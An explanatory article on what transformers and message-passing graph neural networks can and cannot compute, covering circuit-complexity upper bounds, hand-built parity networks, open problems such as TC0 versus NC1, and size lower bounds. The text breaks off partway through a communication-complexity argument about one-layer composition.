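# What transformers and graph neural networks cannot compute, and whether scale changes it

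## What it means to say that a network cannot compute a function

Transformers and graph neural networks are two widely used neural network designs. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words or word pieces, and is the core of GPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other large language model. A graph neural network takes in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Both designs restrict how information moves inside the network. These restrictions can make some problems impossible for the network to solve, and computer scientists have tried to work out which ones.

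An architecture's expressivity is the set of functions it can compute. A function belongs to this set if some choice of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) gives the right answers, whether or not training would find those weights. Saying that a network cannot compute a function is therefore a strong claim, because it rules out every setting of the weights.

### One layer of each network

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In the standard form, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) set it out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a layer has two stages. The attention stage mixes information between positions. For each position *i* it scores every position *j*, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average:

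$$s_{ij} = \frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,Vx_j$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are matrices of weights, and *d*ₖ is the length of the vectors that *Q* and *K* produce. If there are only two positions and their scores are 0 and ln 3, their weights are 1/4 and 3/4. A layer usually runs several of these averages side by side, known as heads, and adds up the results. After that a small network works on each position separately, with no view of the others:

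$$x_i' = y_i + W_2\max(0,\; W_1y_i + b_1) + b_2$$

The same matrices serve every position. After the last layer, the network reads its answer off one vector, typically the last.

Language models add a mask so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Real layers also rescale their vectors (layer normalisation), and this can change which functions the network can compute.

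The formula above describes soft attention, in which every permitted position gets some weight. Many proofs use hard attention instead, where all the weight goes to the top-scoring position or is split equally among positions tied for the top score. Hard attention is easier to analyse, but working models use soft attention, and a limit proved for hard attention need not hold for soft attention.

The most common kind of graph neural network is the message-passing network. Each node *u* holds a vector, its state. In every layer the network collects the states of *u*'s neighbours, combines them, and uses the result to update *u*. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, write the step as

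$$x_u^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}_t\Big(x_u^{(t)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_t\big(\{\!\{x_v^{(t)} : v \in N(u)\}\!\}\big)\Big)$$

where *N(u)* is the set of neighbours, and AGG (combine) and UPD (update) are functions with trainable weights. The double braces mark a collection in which repeats count and order does not. If the neighbours' states are 2, 2 and 5 and AGG is a plain sum, the node receives 9, with no trace of which neighbour sent what. Attention can carry information between any two positions in one layer, whereas message passing moves it one edge per layer. The blindness to order and identity also means that some different graphs look the same to the network, a weakness that researchers measure with a classical colouring procedure, the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test.

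### Every input length, one fixed network

In practice, a language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. Theorists ignore this limit. They fix the weights, the number of layers and (usually) the length of the vectors, and ask whether that one network gives the right answer on inputs of every length, just as a sorting program should sort a list of any length.

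A cap on input length makes most questions about what a network can compute trivial. There are about two million strings of at most 20 bits. A table with two million rows answers any yes-or-no question about them, and a big enough network can store the table. In their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) point out that a maximum length makes every set of strings finite, so classes of problems that differ greatly in difficulty become identical. They answer the objection that nobody feeds a model infinitely long text by noting that context windows keep growing and that GPT-4 Turbo's had already reached 128,000 tokens.

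That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because an impossibility theorem of this kind guarantees a failure at some input length, usually without specifying that length. The first wrong answer might come at 30 tokens, or far beyond any context window that anyone will build. For a given window, it is more useful to ask how large a network must be to handle inputs of that length, which a separate branch of the theory studies.

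### Circuits as a measuring stick

A transformer runs a fixed number of layers, and each layer handles all positions in parallel. The closest model in classical complexity theory is the Boolean circuit, in which gates combine input bits without loops and one gate outputs the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists work with a family of circuits, one for each input length. They usually require the family to be uniform, which means that some simple procedure can write out the circuit for any length.

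Two small problems show how the classes differ. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. For 10110, which contains three, the answer is "odd". Majority is the task of deciding whether more than half the bits are ones. For 10110 the answer is "yes", because three of the five bits are ones.

AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Checking whether a string contains two ones in a row is in AC0. A circuit can use an AND gate for each neighbouring pair and one OR gate to combine their outputs, so its depth is two for strings of any length. Parity and majority are provably outside AC0. The obvious depth-two circuit for parity needs one AND gate for every string with an odd number of ones, or 16 gates for 5 bits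 and more than 500 trillion for 50.

TC0 adds majority gates, which let circuits count. Majority then takes one gate, and parity takes a few layers of them, using a method that goes back to a 1986 construction by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether there are at least *j* ones. For 10110, the tests "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to 5 give 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The count is exactly *j* when "at least *j*" holds and "at least *j* + 1" fails, which here happens at *j* = 3. An OR gate over the odd values of *j* then gives the parity.

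NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. For two bits, parity is (*x*₁ OR *x*₂) AND NOT (*x*₁ AND *x*₂). For eight bits, a circuit applies this block to four pairs, then to the two pairs of results, then to the last pair. A million bits take 20 rounds.

Two further problems are among the hardest in NC1. Permutation tracking, also called the S5 word problem, means following the order of five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. Strobl and colleagues illustrate it with three objects and a rotation that moves each one along by a place. Three rotations restore the original order, but two do not. Five objects have 120 possible orders. Someone reading the sequence one step at a time only has to remember the current order. A circuit can merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as it does for parity, and finish in logarithmic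 depth. Boolean formula evaluation means working out whether an expression such as ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) is true. This one is, since NOT 0 is 1.

Both problems are complete for NC1. Every other problem in the class can be translated into either of them by very simple means, so a TC0 circuit family for either one would put all of NC1 in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that this cannot happen, but nobody has proved it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli et al., August 2026) still called the separation of TC0 from NC1 a 40-year-old open problem.

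The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026 have not settled it either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists forty families of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles describes this separation. In November an AI system at Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the theorem concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers and does not imply any separation of the ordinary Boolean classes. Some problems are known to lie outside uniform TC0 without any unproven assumption. One is computing the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without its minus signs, but this is much harder than tracking five objects.

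Theorists use such classes to state limits. An upper bound on an architecture is a proof that everything it can compute lies inside some class, so it cannot compute anything outside that class. The best-known example is the theorem that a single pass of a transformer with modest numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0. Parity is in TC0, so the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem rules out permutation tracking only if TC0 and NC1 differ, which is unproved, so that limit is a conditional result.

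A lower bound is a proof that the architecture can compute something, usually given by writing down the weights. One layer is enough to compute majority. If attention weights all positions equally, the average it produces is the share of ones, and the position encoding can supply a threshold just above one half. For 10110, the share is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.55 gives the right answer.

### Three questions, and how parity answers them

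A network may fail at a task because no weights solve it, because such weights exist but training does not find them, or because training finds weights that work on inputs like the training examples but fail on larger ones. People often confuse these explanations, and parity is the standard example for distinguishing them.

A transformer can compute parity, given enough layers. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built one by hand with two layers and nine-dimensional vectors. For a string of *n* bits containing *k* ones, the first layer averages the bits to get *k/n*, and its position-wise network marks position *k*. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether *k* is odd or even. The network scored perfectly on random strings of 1 to 1,000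 bits, although its decision margin shrank roughly as 1/*n*².

The network was not completely fixed, because its position encoding contains *i/n*, so the encoding of the fifth token changes whenever the string gets longer. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer, 2025) removed this dependence with a three-layer construction. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proved that one layer is not enough, whatever the weights, and gave a four-layer network that uses ordinary soft attention, works with or without a mask, and needs no layer normalisation.

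Chiang and Cholak did not find such weights by training. They trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, and the same position encodings, as their hand-built one, but the networks did not learn parity under any settings they tried. To see why, they varied one weight of the hand-built solution, the one that computes *k/n*. The error rose and fell so rapidly around the correct value that training, which follows the slope of the error, would have little chance of finding it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also describes parity as a function that the architecture can express but has difficulty learning.

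Training can succeed when all strings have the same short length. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trained a separate network for each length from 4 to 30, with ten random starts each, and kept the runs that converged. When they made small random changes to the weights of the parity networks, the error rose more sharply for longer strings. String length made little difference for networks trained on majority.

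Transformers that learn parity on short strings mostly fail on longer ones. Several earlier studies had found this, and Hahn and Rofin proved a reason for it. Even the slightest departure from the exact solution leads, on average, to failure once the strings are long enough, and training always stops slightly short of it.

Length generalisation is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Yang and colleagues treat it as the empirical test of whether a network has learned the underlying algorithm. Expressivity does not predict length generalisation well. Yang and colleagues trained transformers to recognise two very similar sets of strings, one built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, the other from *ab* and *aabb*. They trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on strings of up to 150. Performance on the longer strings differed sharply between the two sets, and no earlier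 theory explained the difference.

If no weights compute a function at every length, training cannot find any that do, but showing that such weights exist does not settle the other two questions.

### Kinds of scale

"Scale" in ordinary talk about AI lumps together several resources that behave differently in the theorems.

- Layers. Each one adds a round of parallel computation. For parity, the step from one layer to two turns an impossible task into a possible one. In a message-passing network, more layers also let information travel further across the graph.
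- Parameters, which grow with the number of heads and the length of the vectors as well as with the number of layers. Theorists sometimes let the vectors get longer as the input does, and sometimes not.
- Numerical precision, the count of bits in each stored number. An equal average over *n* tokens gives each a weight of 1/*n*, and with a fixed number of bits that weight rounds to zero once *n* is large enough. Many theorems therefore assume logarithmic precision, which for a million tokens means a small multiple of 20 bits.
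- Training data. It plays no part in expressivity and matters a great deal to the other two questions.
- Reasoning tokens, or chain of thought: intermediate tokens that a model writes and then reads before it answers. Each one costs another pass through the network, so the total computation can grow with the problem while the weights stay the same. Padding tokens, which are blank and carry no information, add only room for parallel work.

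A theorem about transformers of fixed depth covers a network with 100 layers as well as one with 32, because neither depth grows with the input. The larger network may give right answers up to a much greater input length, possibly beyond anything a user will type. The theorem would then still be true but would not matter in practice. A resource that grows with the input, as the number of reasoning tokens can, changes the theorem's assumptions.

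### What proofs, small networks and large models can show

Only a proof can establish that no weights let a network compute a function, because no experiment can try them all. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the network, with stated assumptions about attention, precision and masking, and small changes to these assumptions can reverse the result. For example, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity with soft attention, but not with hard attention that puts all its weight on a single position even when several tie for the top score. Most such theorems also describe the limit of very long inputs, which Hahn and Rofin list as a limitation of their own work.

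Experiments on small networks trained from scratch test training and length generalisation directly. The experimenter knows the right algorithm, controls every training example and can test at any length. Success at length 500 is solid evidence about that length, but failure is weaker evidence because another learning rate, position encoding or training set might have worked. Failure therefore cannot show that the architecture is unable to compute the function.

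Tests of large language models measure the systems that people use, but the experimenter controls much less. The training data are mostly unknown, and a model may reason at length or call a calculator before it answers. A wrong answer on a long problem is equally consistent with a limit of expressivity, a gap in training, or an error in one of hundreds of steps. Such a test can find the problem size at which a given model starts to fail, but explaining the failure also requires a proof or a controlled experiment.

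## Proofs that a single pass of a transformer is limited

A single pass is one run through the layers, from the input tokens to one answer, with no intermediate tokens. Most proofs of its limits show that for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, one can build a family of circuits that gives the same answers. The transformer therefore cannot compute anything outside the class those circuits belong to. That class depends mainly on the type of attention and on numerical precision.

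### Replacing each operation with a circuit

Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2022 paper by Hao, Angluin and Frank on hard attention for the basic argument. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) extended the argument to soft attention. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the whole vector at each position fits into *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens and *c* is a constant. With 1,024 tokens and *c* = 3, that is 30 bits, which is enough for pointers to a few other positions but not for a copy of the whole input.

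Under this assumption, a circuit can use a lookup table for any step that involves only a few vectors. A string of *c* log *n* bits has only *n*ᶜ possible values. The circuit has one AND gate for each value, which outputs 1 on that value alone. Each output bit has an OR gate that takes input from the AND gates of the values for which the bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates at the bottom, the table is three levels deep, whatever function it stores. For 30 bits it has about a billion rows, which is large but still polynomial in *n*.

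A transformer layer then turns into five blocks:

1. For every pair of positions *i* and *j*, a table computes the unnormalised attention weight from the two vectors.
2. For every *i*, an adder sums these weights over all *j*.
3. For every pair, a table divides the weight by that sum and multiplies the result by the vector at *j*.
4. For every *i*, a second adder sums the products. The result is the output of the attention head.
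5. For every *i*, a table applies the position-wise network to the outputs of the heads and the old vector.

The blocks for different positions and heads run in parallel, so they add gates but no depth. If an adder has depth *D*, the layer has depth 9 + 2*D*. A network of *L* layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2*D*)*L*, where the first three levels turn tokens into vectors. Extra layers make the circuit deeper, and extra heads or longer vectors make it larger. If the number of layers, the number of heads and the vector length don't grow with the input, neither does the depth.

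Since a table can hold any function, the theorem covers every attention formula and every position-wise network that respects the precision limit, but the resulting circuit is enormous. A model with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits at each position stores 65,536 bits there. For a million tokens, this makes *c* about 3,300, so one table would need about a million to the power of 3,300 rows. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems of moderate length.

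### Why a maximum is easy and an average is not

The circuit's complexity class now depends on the adders. Unique hard attention, which puts all the weight on a single position, does not need them. The circuit uses tables to compare every pair of scores. For each position, an AND gate then checks that its score beats all scores to its left and at least equals all scores to its right. If the scores are 4, 9, 9 and 2, only the gate for position 2 outputs 1, because position 3 only ties with position 2. OR gates, one for each output bit, then copy the winning position's vector. The circuit has fixed depth and uses only AND, OR and NOT gates, so it is in AC0.

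For unique hard attention, the bound holds at any precision because the network can produce only a limited number of different vectors. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its token and position, so with two kinds of token and 1,000 positions there are at most 2,000 vectors. After a layer with one head, each vector depends on two of these, its own and the one the head picked, so there are at most 4 million. After two layers there are at most 16 trillion, and a 44-bit label is enough to identify each one. The circuit can compute with these labels instead of the vectors' entries.

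No AC0 circuit can average *n* bits, one per position, to logarithmic precision. If one could, a small table could check whether the average exceeds one half, and the combined circuit would compute majority, which is provably outside AC0.

Majority gates make addition possible. Whole numbers can be added by extending the method for counting ones described earlier. To add 3, 1 and 2, a table rewrites each number as a row of ones followed by zeros: 111, 100 and 110. Threshold gates then test whether the nine bits contain at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The tests pass up to six, so the sum is 6. If *n* numbers are each at most *n*ᶜ, the rows contain *n*ᶜ⁺¹ bits in total, which is polynomial in *n*. Floating-point numbers need more care, because the exact sum of a huge number and a tiny one takes many bits. Merrill and Sabharwal drop the tiny terms in their model, as real computers do,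 and prove that threshold circuits of fixed depth can do this rounded addition.

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the resulting upper bounds. Transformers with unique hard attention can compute only functions in AC0, and the same is true of transformers with soft attention if every number has a constant number of bits. With logarithmic precision, transformers with soft attention can compute only functions in TC0, as can those with hard attention that averages over tied positions.

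The constant-precision result is the surprising one, since soft attention takes averages. Roughly speaking, it holds because rounding destroys those averages. If a network rounds its attention weights to multiples of 1/256, any weight below 1/512 becomes zero, and at most 512 positions can have a weight of 1/512 or more. Counting up to a fixed number like this needs no majority gates. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma showed in 2024 that the bound still holds when the vectors get longer with the input. Real hardware uses a constant number of bits, but 32 bits are more than the logarithm of any context window in use, so logarithmic precision is the more accurate model at the lengths that matter.

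### Parity on five bits

Michael Hahn first proved in 2020 that hard attention cannot compute parity. A one-layer example shows the difficulty. A network with one unique-hard-attention head reads a string of five bits, the last of which is 0, and takes its answer from the last position. The head scores each position by its place and its bit, so nine scores are possible: two for each of the first four positions and one for the fifth. Suppose the highest score belongs to position 2 when it holds a 1.

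The strings 01000 and 11000 both have a 1 in position 2 and a 0 at the end, so the head picks position 2 in both and the network computes the same answer. But the first string contains one 1 and the second contains two, so one answer is wrong. If some other score is the highest, a different pair of strings shows the same failure. A layer with *H* heads uses at most *H* + 1 bits in such a case, so *H* + 2 bits are enough to make it fail.

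With more layers, each position may attend to a different position, and later layers can combine the results. The circuit argument covers this case. AC0 circuits of polynomial size can simulate a hard-attention transformer of any fixed depth, but AC0 circuits for parity must be exponentially large, so no such transformer can compute parity.

The proof that small, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity dates from the 1980s. It sets most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. If an AND gate has 30 inputs, each with a 40 per cent chance of becoming 0, the chance that the gate is not fixed at 0 is less than one in a million. OR gates become fixed at 1 in the same way. Gates with few inputs may remain unfixed, but they depend on few bits. Repeating this removes the circuit's layers one after another until its output depends on only a few of the free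 bits, while parity still depends on all of them. The argument fails for majority gates, which matters later.

Soft attention gets around the problem by counting. On 10110, where *n* = 5 and the number of ones is *k* = 3, the first layer of Chiang and Cholak's network gives every position the average *k*/*n* = 0.6. Position *i* already holds *i*/*n*, and its position-wise network computes

$$\max\left(0,\tfrac{k-i+1}{n}\right)-2\max\left(0,\tfrac{k-i}{n}\right)+\max\left(0,\tfrac{k-i-1}{n}\right)$$

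This is 0.2 − 0 + 0 = 0.2 at position 3, 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 0 at position 2, and 0 at every other position. The layer has marked position *k* with the value 1/*n*.

In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even positions. Suppose that favoured positions score 1 and the others 0. The odd head then gives position 3 a weight of 0.268 and outputs 0.054, while the even head gives it 0.119 and outputs 0.024. The odd head's output is larger, so the answer is "odd". For 10010, the mark is at position 2, the odd head outputs 0.020 and the even head 0.064, so the answer is "even". If there are no ones, both outputs are zero, which the network can also classify as "even".

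To place the mark, the network must distinguish *k*/*n* from its neighbours (*k* − 1)/*n* and (*k* + 1)/*n*. For a million tokens this takes about 20 bits of precision, more than a 16-bit number holds.

### How close the bounds come to the truth

An upper bound is tight if the architecture can compute everything in the class. Li and colleagues proved that the bounds for soft attention are tight if the length of the vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. Transformers with constant precision then compute exactly AC0, and those with logarithmic precision compute exactly TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal did not determine whether transformers with vectors of fixed length can compute everything in TC0. But they showed that for any fixed depth, there is a transformer that takes a threshold circuit of that depth and an input, and computes the circuit's output. These transformers can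 therefore compute any function in TC0 if their input includes a suitable circuit.

The AC0 bound is not tight for unique hard attention. Barceló, Kozachinskiy, Lin and Podolskii (2024), cited by Kolaitis and Sengupta, found problems in AC0 that no such transformer can solve. They also used logic to describe a large part of what these transformers can do. In first-order logic over strings, variables stand for positions, and an example of a sentence is "there is a position *i* that holds an *a*". Transformers with unique hard attention can recognise every set of strings that such sentences define, even when the sentences use arbitrary properties of a single position, such as whether its number is even or prime. The position encoding can supply these properties. Defining all of AC0 also requires a relation between two positions that gives the *j*-th binary digit of the number *i*. Adding a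 quantifier that means "for most positions" to the logic for AC0 gives TC0.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) proved that transformers with unique hard attention, a strict mask and no position encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages. A strict mask lets each position see only the positions before it, not itself. The star-free languages are those that regular expressions can describe with union, concatenation and complement, but without the star, the operator for unlimited repetition. They are also the sets of strings that first-order logic can define when its only relation is "comes before".

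An example of attention acting as a quantifier makes the proof easier to follow. Consider the rule "every *b* has an *a* somewhere before it" and the string *bab*. In the first layer, each position attends to an earlier *a* if there is one. Position 1 holds a *b* with nothing before it, so it flags a violation. Position 3 attends to the *a* at position 2 and raises no flag. In the second layer, the last position attends to the flag at position 1, and the transformer rejects the string. Each additional quantifier in a rule requires more attention of this kind. Parity is not star-free, which is consistent with the limit Hahn proved, although a machine with only two states can track it by reading from left to right.

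According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, soft attention can simulate most kinds of hard attention, so these descriptions also give some information about what working models are capable of.

### Which impossibilities are certain

TC0 is a small class, but it is hard to prove that a given problem lies outside it. Proofs of limits on transformers with logarithmic precision therefore differ in how much they assume. In the table, TC0 means uniform TC0.

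| Task | Transformers that cannot do it | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, majority | Unique hard attention; soft attention with constant precision | None |
| Planning and other PSPACE-complete problems | Soft attention with logarithmic precision | None |
| Permanent of a matrix | Soft attention with logarithmic precision | None |
| Satisfiability of logical formulas (SAT) | Soft attention with logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ NP |
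| Satisfiability of "if–then" rules (Horn clauses); deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | Soft attention with logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ P |
| Permutation tracking, formula evaluation | Soft attention with logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The second and third rows depend on uniformity. Without it, a circuit family can use an unrelated circuit for each input length, and so can solve problems that no computer program can. If we number all possible programs, the circuit for length *n* can store one bit recording whether program *n* ever stops. Earlier upper bounds on transformers allowed such families, so nobody could compare them with classes of ordinary programs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a program with only logarithmic memory can write out the circuits for transformers. The program pads all blocks of the same kind to the same size, so a short formula gives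 the address of each wire, and it needs to keep track of little more than the current layer and position.

A program with logarithmic memory can therefore do whatever a transformer with logarithmic precision can do in a single pass. PSPACE is the class of problems that programs can solve with polynomial memory, and a classical theorem shows that it includes problems that logarithmic memory is not enough to solve. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is planning, which here means deciding whether some sequence of allowed actions leads from a starting situation to a goal. So no transformer with logarithmic precision can solve planning in a single pass for inputs of every length.

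Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if a program can compute each part of the circuits in logarithmic time. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits meet only a looser standard, in which the program uses logarithmic memory, so they listed the permanent as a conditional limit. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2025) proved the same upper bound with circuits that meet the logarithmic-time standard, which removes the condition.

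The classes in the lower rows are nested, with TC0 inside NC1, NC1 inside P, P inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE. Uniform TC0 and PSPACE differ, so at least one of these classes must be strictly smaller than the next, but no one has proved which. The result in the last row depends on the strongest assumption, that TC0 differs from NC1. This would imply that TC0 also differs from P and NP, but TC0 could differ from P and still equal NC1. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish the limit on satisfiability but not the one on permutation tracking.

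An unproved hypothesis can turn out to be false. Many conditional results in complexity theory relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP brought it back to 96. The limits on transformers did not depend on the refuted hypothesis. But the limit on keeping track of objects through many changes, which people apply to language models most often, is in the last row of the table.

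These limits all concern exact answers on every input, so a network could answer most inputs correctly without contradicting them. They also stop applying once the model reads its own output, because the proofs cover only a single pass.

### Why nobody has separated TC0 from NC1

As of early December 2026, whether TC0 equals NC1 is still open. Researchers in the field post their results on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC). The newest part of ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), which runs to 21 November, lists 48 reports, and none is about separating the two classes.

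The known lower bounds for threshold circuits are weak, even for circuits with only two layers of gates. For a decade, the best result was a function that needs nearly *n*² gates at depth two. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised this to nearly *n*²·⁵. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proved a bound of nearly *n*³ on the number of wires, the connections between gates. A proof that a function is outside TC0 must rule out every polynomial number of gates at every fixed depth.

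The hard functions in these results come from Eᴺᴾ, the class of problems that programs can solve in exponential time if they can get the answer to any NP question in one step, so they are not everyday problems either. Slides by Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) describe the big open problem as whether Eᴺᴾ, or even NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time, lies outside non-uniform TC0. If even these enormous classes might have small threshold circuits of fixed depth, a proof that permutation tracking does not have them seems far off.

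One reason is that random restrictions, the method used to prove lower bounds against AC0, work poorly on majority gates. If coin flips set 900 of a gate's 1,000 inputs, about 450 will be ones, give or take 15, and the 100 free inputs can still decide the result. The gate reliably becomes constant only if almost every input is fixed. At depth two, Chen and colleagues leave so few inputs free that most gates become constant, and then approximate the remaining gates with polynomials. This gives them an algorithm that estimates how often a circuit outputs 1, slightly faster than trying all inputs. A general method due to Ryan Williams turns such an algorithm into a lower bound.

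A second reason is the natural-proofs barrier, which Razborov and Rudich described in the 1990s. Most lower-bound proofs identify an easily checked property that nearly all functions have but no function with small circuits has. Such a property would distinguish random functions from those with small circuits. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. If those assumptions hold, no proof of this type can work against TC0.

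A proof that permutation tracking needs *n*¹·² wires at every fixed depth would supply the missing proof that it is outside TC0, because any polynomial-size solution can be shrunk to a nearly linear one of greater, but still fixed, depth. Suppose threshold circuits of fixed depth could track permutations with *n*³ wires. One could then cut the sequence into blocks of *n*⁰·⁰⁵ rearrangements, run a small copy of the circuit on each block, replace each block with its combined rearrangement, and repeat. The first round has *n*⁰·⁹⁵ blocks that need *n*⁰·¹⁵ wires each, or *n*¹·¹ in total. Later rounds need fewer, and 20 rounds are enough. *TC0 wires*, a page about open problems last checked in August 2026, credits Allender and Koucký (2010) with a theorem of this kind for formula evaluation.

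Chen and Tell (2018), in *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits “Just Beyond” Known Lower Bounds*, showed that an even weaker lower bound would be enough to prove that TC0 and NC1 are different. The known bound, from 1997, is that parity needs *n* to the power 1 + *c*⁻ᵈ wires at depth *d*, with *c* about 2.41. That is *n*¹·⁰⁷ at depth 3 and *n*¹·⁰⁰⁰² at depth 10. It would be enough for the same formula to hold for every *c* above 1, at large enough depths, for a problem as hard as permutation tracking. With *c* = 1.1, the formula gives *n*¹·³⁹ at depth 10. Nobody has improved the constant for any such problem.

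AI-written proofs from autumn 2026 gave new lower bounds for related kinds of computation. Aaronson noted that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end in a diagonalisation, an old technique that should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. But Lance Fortnow judged on the blog Computational Complexity that the proofs supply no technique for separating the traditional classes. For AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates, an OpenAI paper proved a larger lower bound on the number of gates an explicit function needs at depth three, the first such improvement in four decades. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) then proved stronger bounds.

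OpenAI's paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication implies that ordinary circuits of any depth, with two inputs per gate, need slightly more than a linear number of gates to check whether all the words in a list are different. Go Check Yourself worked out this step in the proof checker Lean in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). Researchers had long regarded a bound of this kind as a barrier. But the bound does not separate TC0 from NC1, because a circuit of fixed depth can solve the problem by comparing every pair of words using only AND, OR and NOT gates.

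## Proofs about how large a transformer must be for a given problem

The limits in the previous section apply to one fixed network that must handle inputs of every length. In practice, a company that finds its model too small can train a larger one, and it needs right answers only at the lengths its customers use. For any given length, some large enough network answers every input correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that the network is small enough to be practical.

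### Universal approximation and its price

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) made the argument precise in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* They fix the number of tokens *n* and the length *d* of the vectors that represent them, and bound the vectors' entries. They prove that for any continuous function that turns one such sequence into another, and any tolerance, some transformer with position encodings approximates the function to within that tolerance. Each layer needs only two heads that each pass on a single number and a position-wise network of four hidden units. Only the number of layers has to grow. The tolerance applies to the average error over all inputs, so the network can be far off on a small share of them.

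The construction works as a lookup table. The first layers round every entry to a grid. Attention then gives each position a number that is different for every possible grid sequence, so each position's vector identifies the whole rounded input. The remaining layers replace these numbers with the correct outputs, using a few layers for each grid sequence. The number of layers therefore grows in proportion to the number of grid sequences, which is about 10²⁰ for ten tokens of two entries each, rounded to one decimal place.

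No design avoids this explosion in size for arbitrary functions. A network with *W* weights of *p* bits each has at most 2^(*Wp*) settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. But there are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of *n* bits, one for each way of filling in a table with 2ⁿ rows. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion weights, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A table for 42-bit inputs has 4.4 trillion rows. So a network of GPT-3's size cannot compute most yes-or-no functions of 42 bits, whatever its architecture and however it was trained. With ten times as many weights, the same limit would apply at 45 bits.

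The functions people care about are not arbitrary, though. Two layers are enough to compute the parity of a thousand bits, although a table of its values would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The counting argument gives no information about a particular task, so theorists have to study how much width and depth the task requires.

### One layer cannot look something up twice

Many questions take two lookups in a row. Suppose a prompt lists the town where each person was born and the country each town is in, then asks in which country Ann was born. If *g* gives the town for each person and *f* gives the country for each town, the answer is *f*(*g*(Ann)), the composition of the two functions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer cannot compute such compositions once the lists are long enough.

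The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange when each holds part of a problem. Faye has the table *f*, Grace has the table *g*, and Xavier, who must give the answer, knows only that the question is about Ann. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier a message but may not talk to each other. Grace can look up Ann and send one town. Faye does not know which town matters, so her message has to include the whole table. If there are *n* towns and *n* possible values for each, that takes *n* log₂ *n* bits.

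An attention layer works under the same restriction. The last position, which holds the question, computes the output of each head as

$$y = \frac{\sum_{j \in f} e^{s_j} v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in g} e^{s_j} v_j \;+\; \dots}{\sum_{j \in f} e^{s_j} \;+\; \sum_{j \in g} e^{s_j} \;+\; \dots}$$

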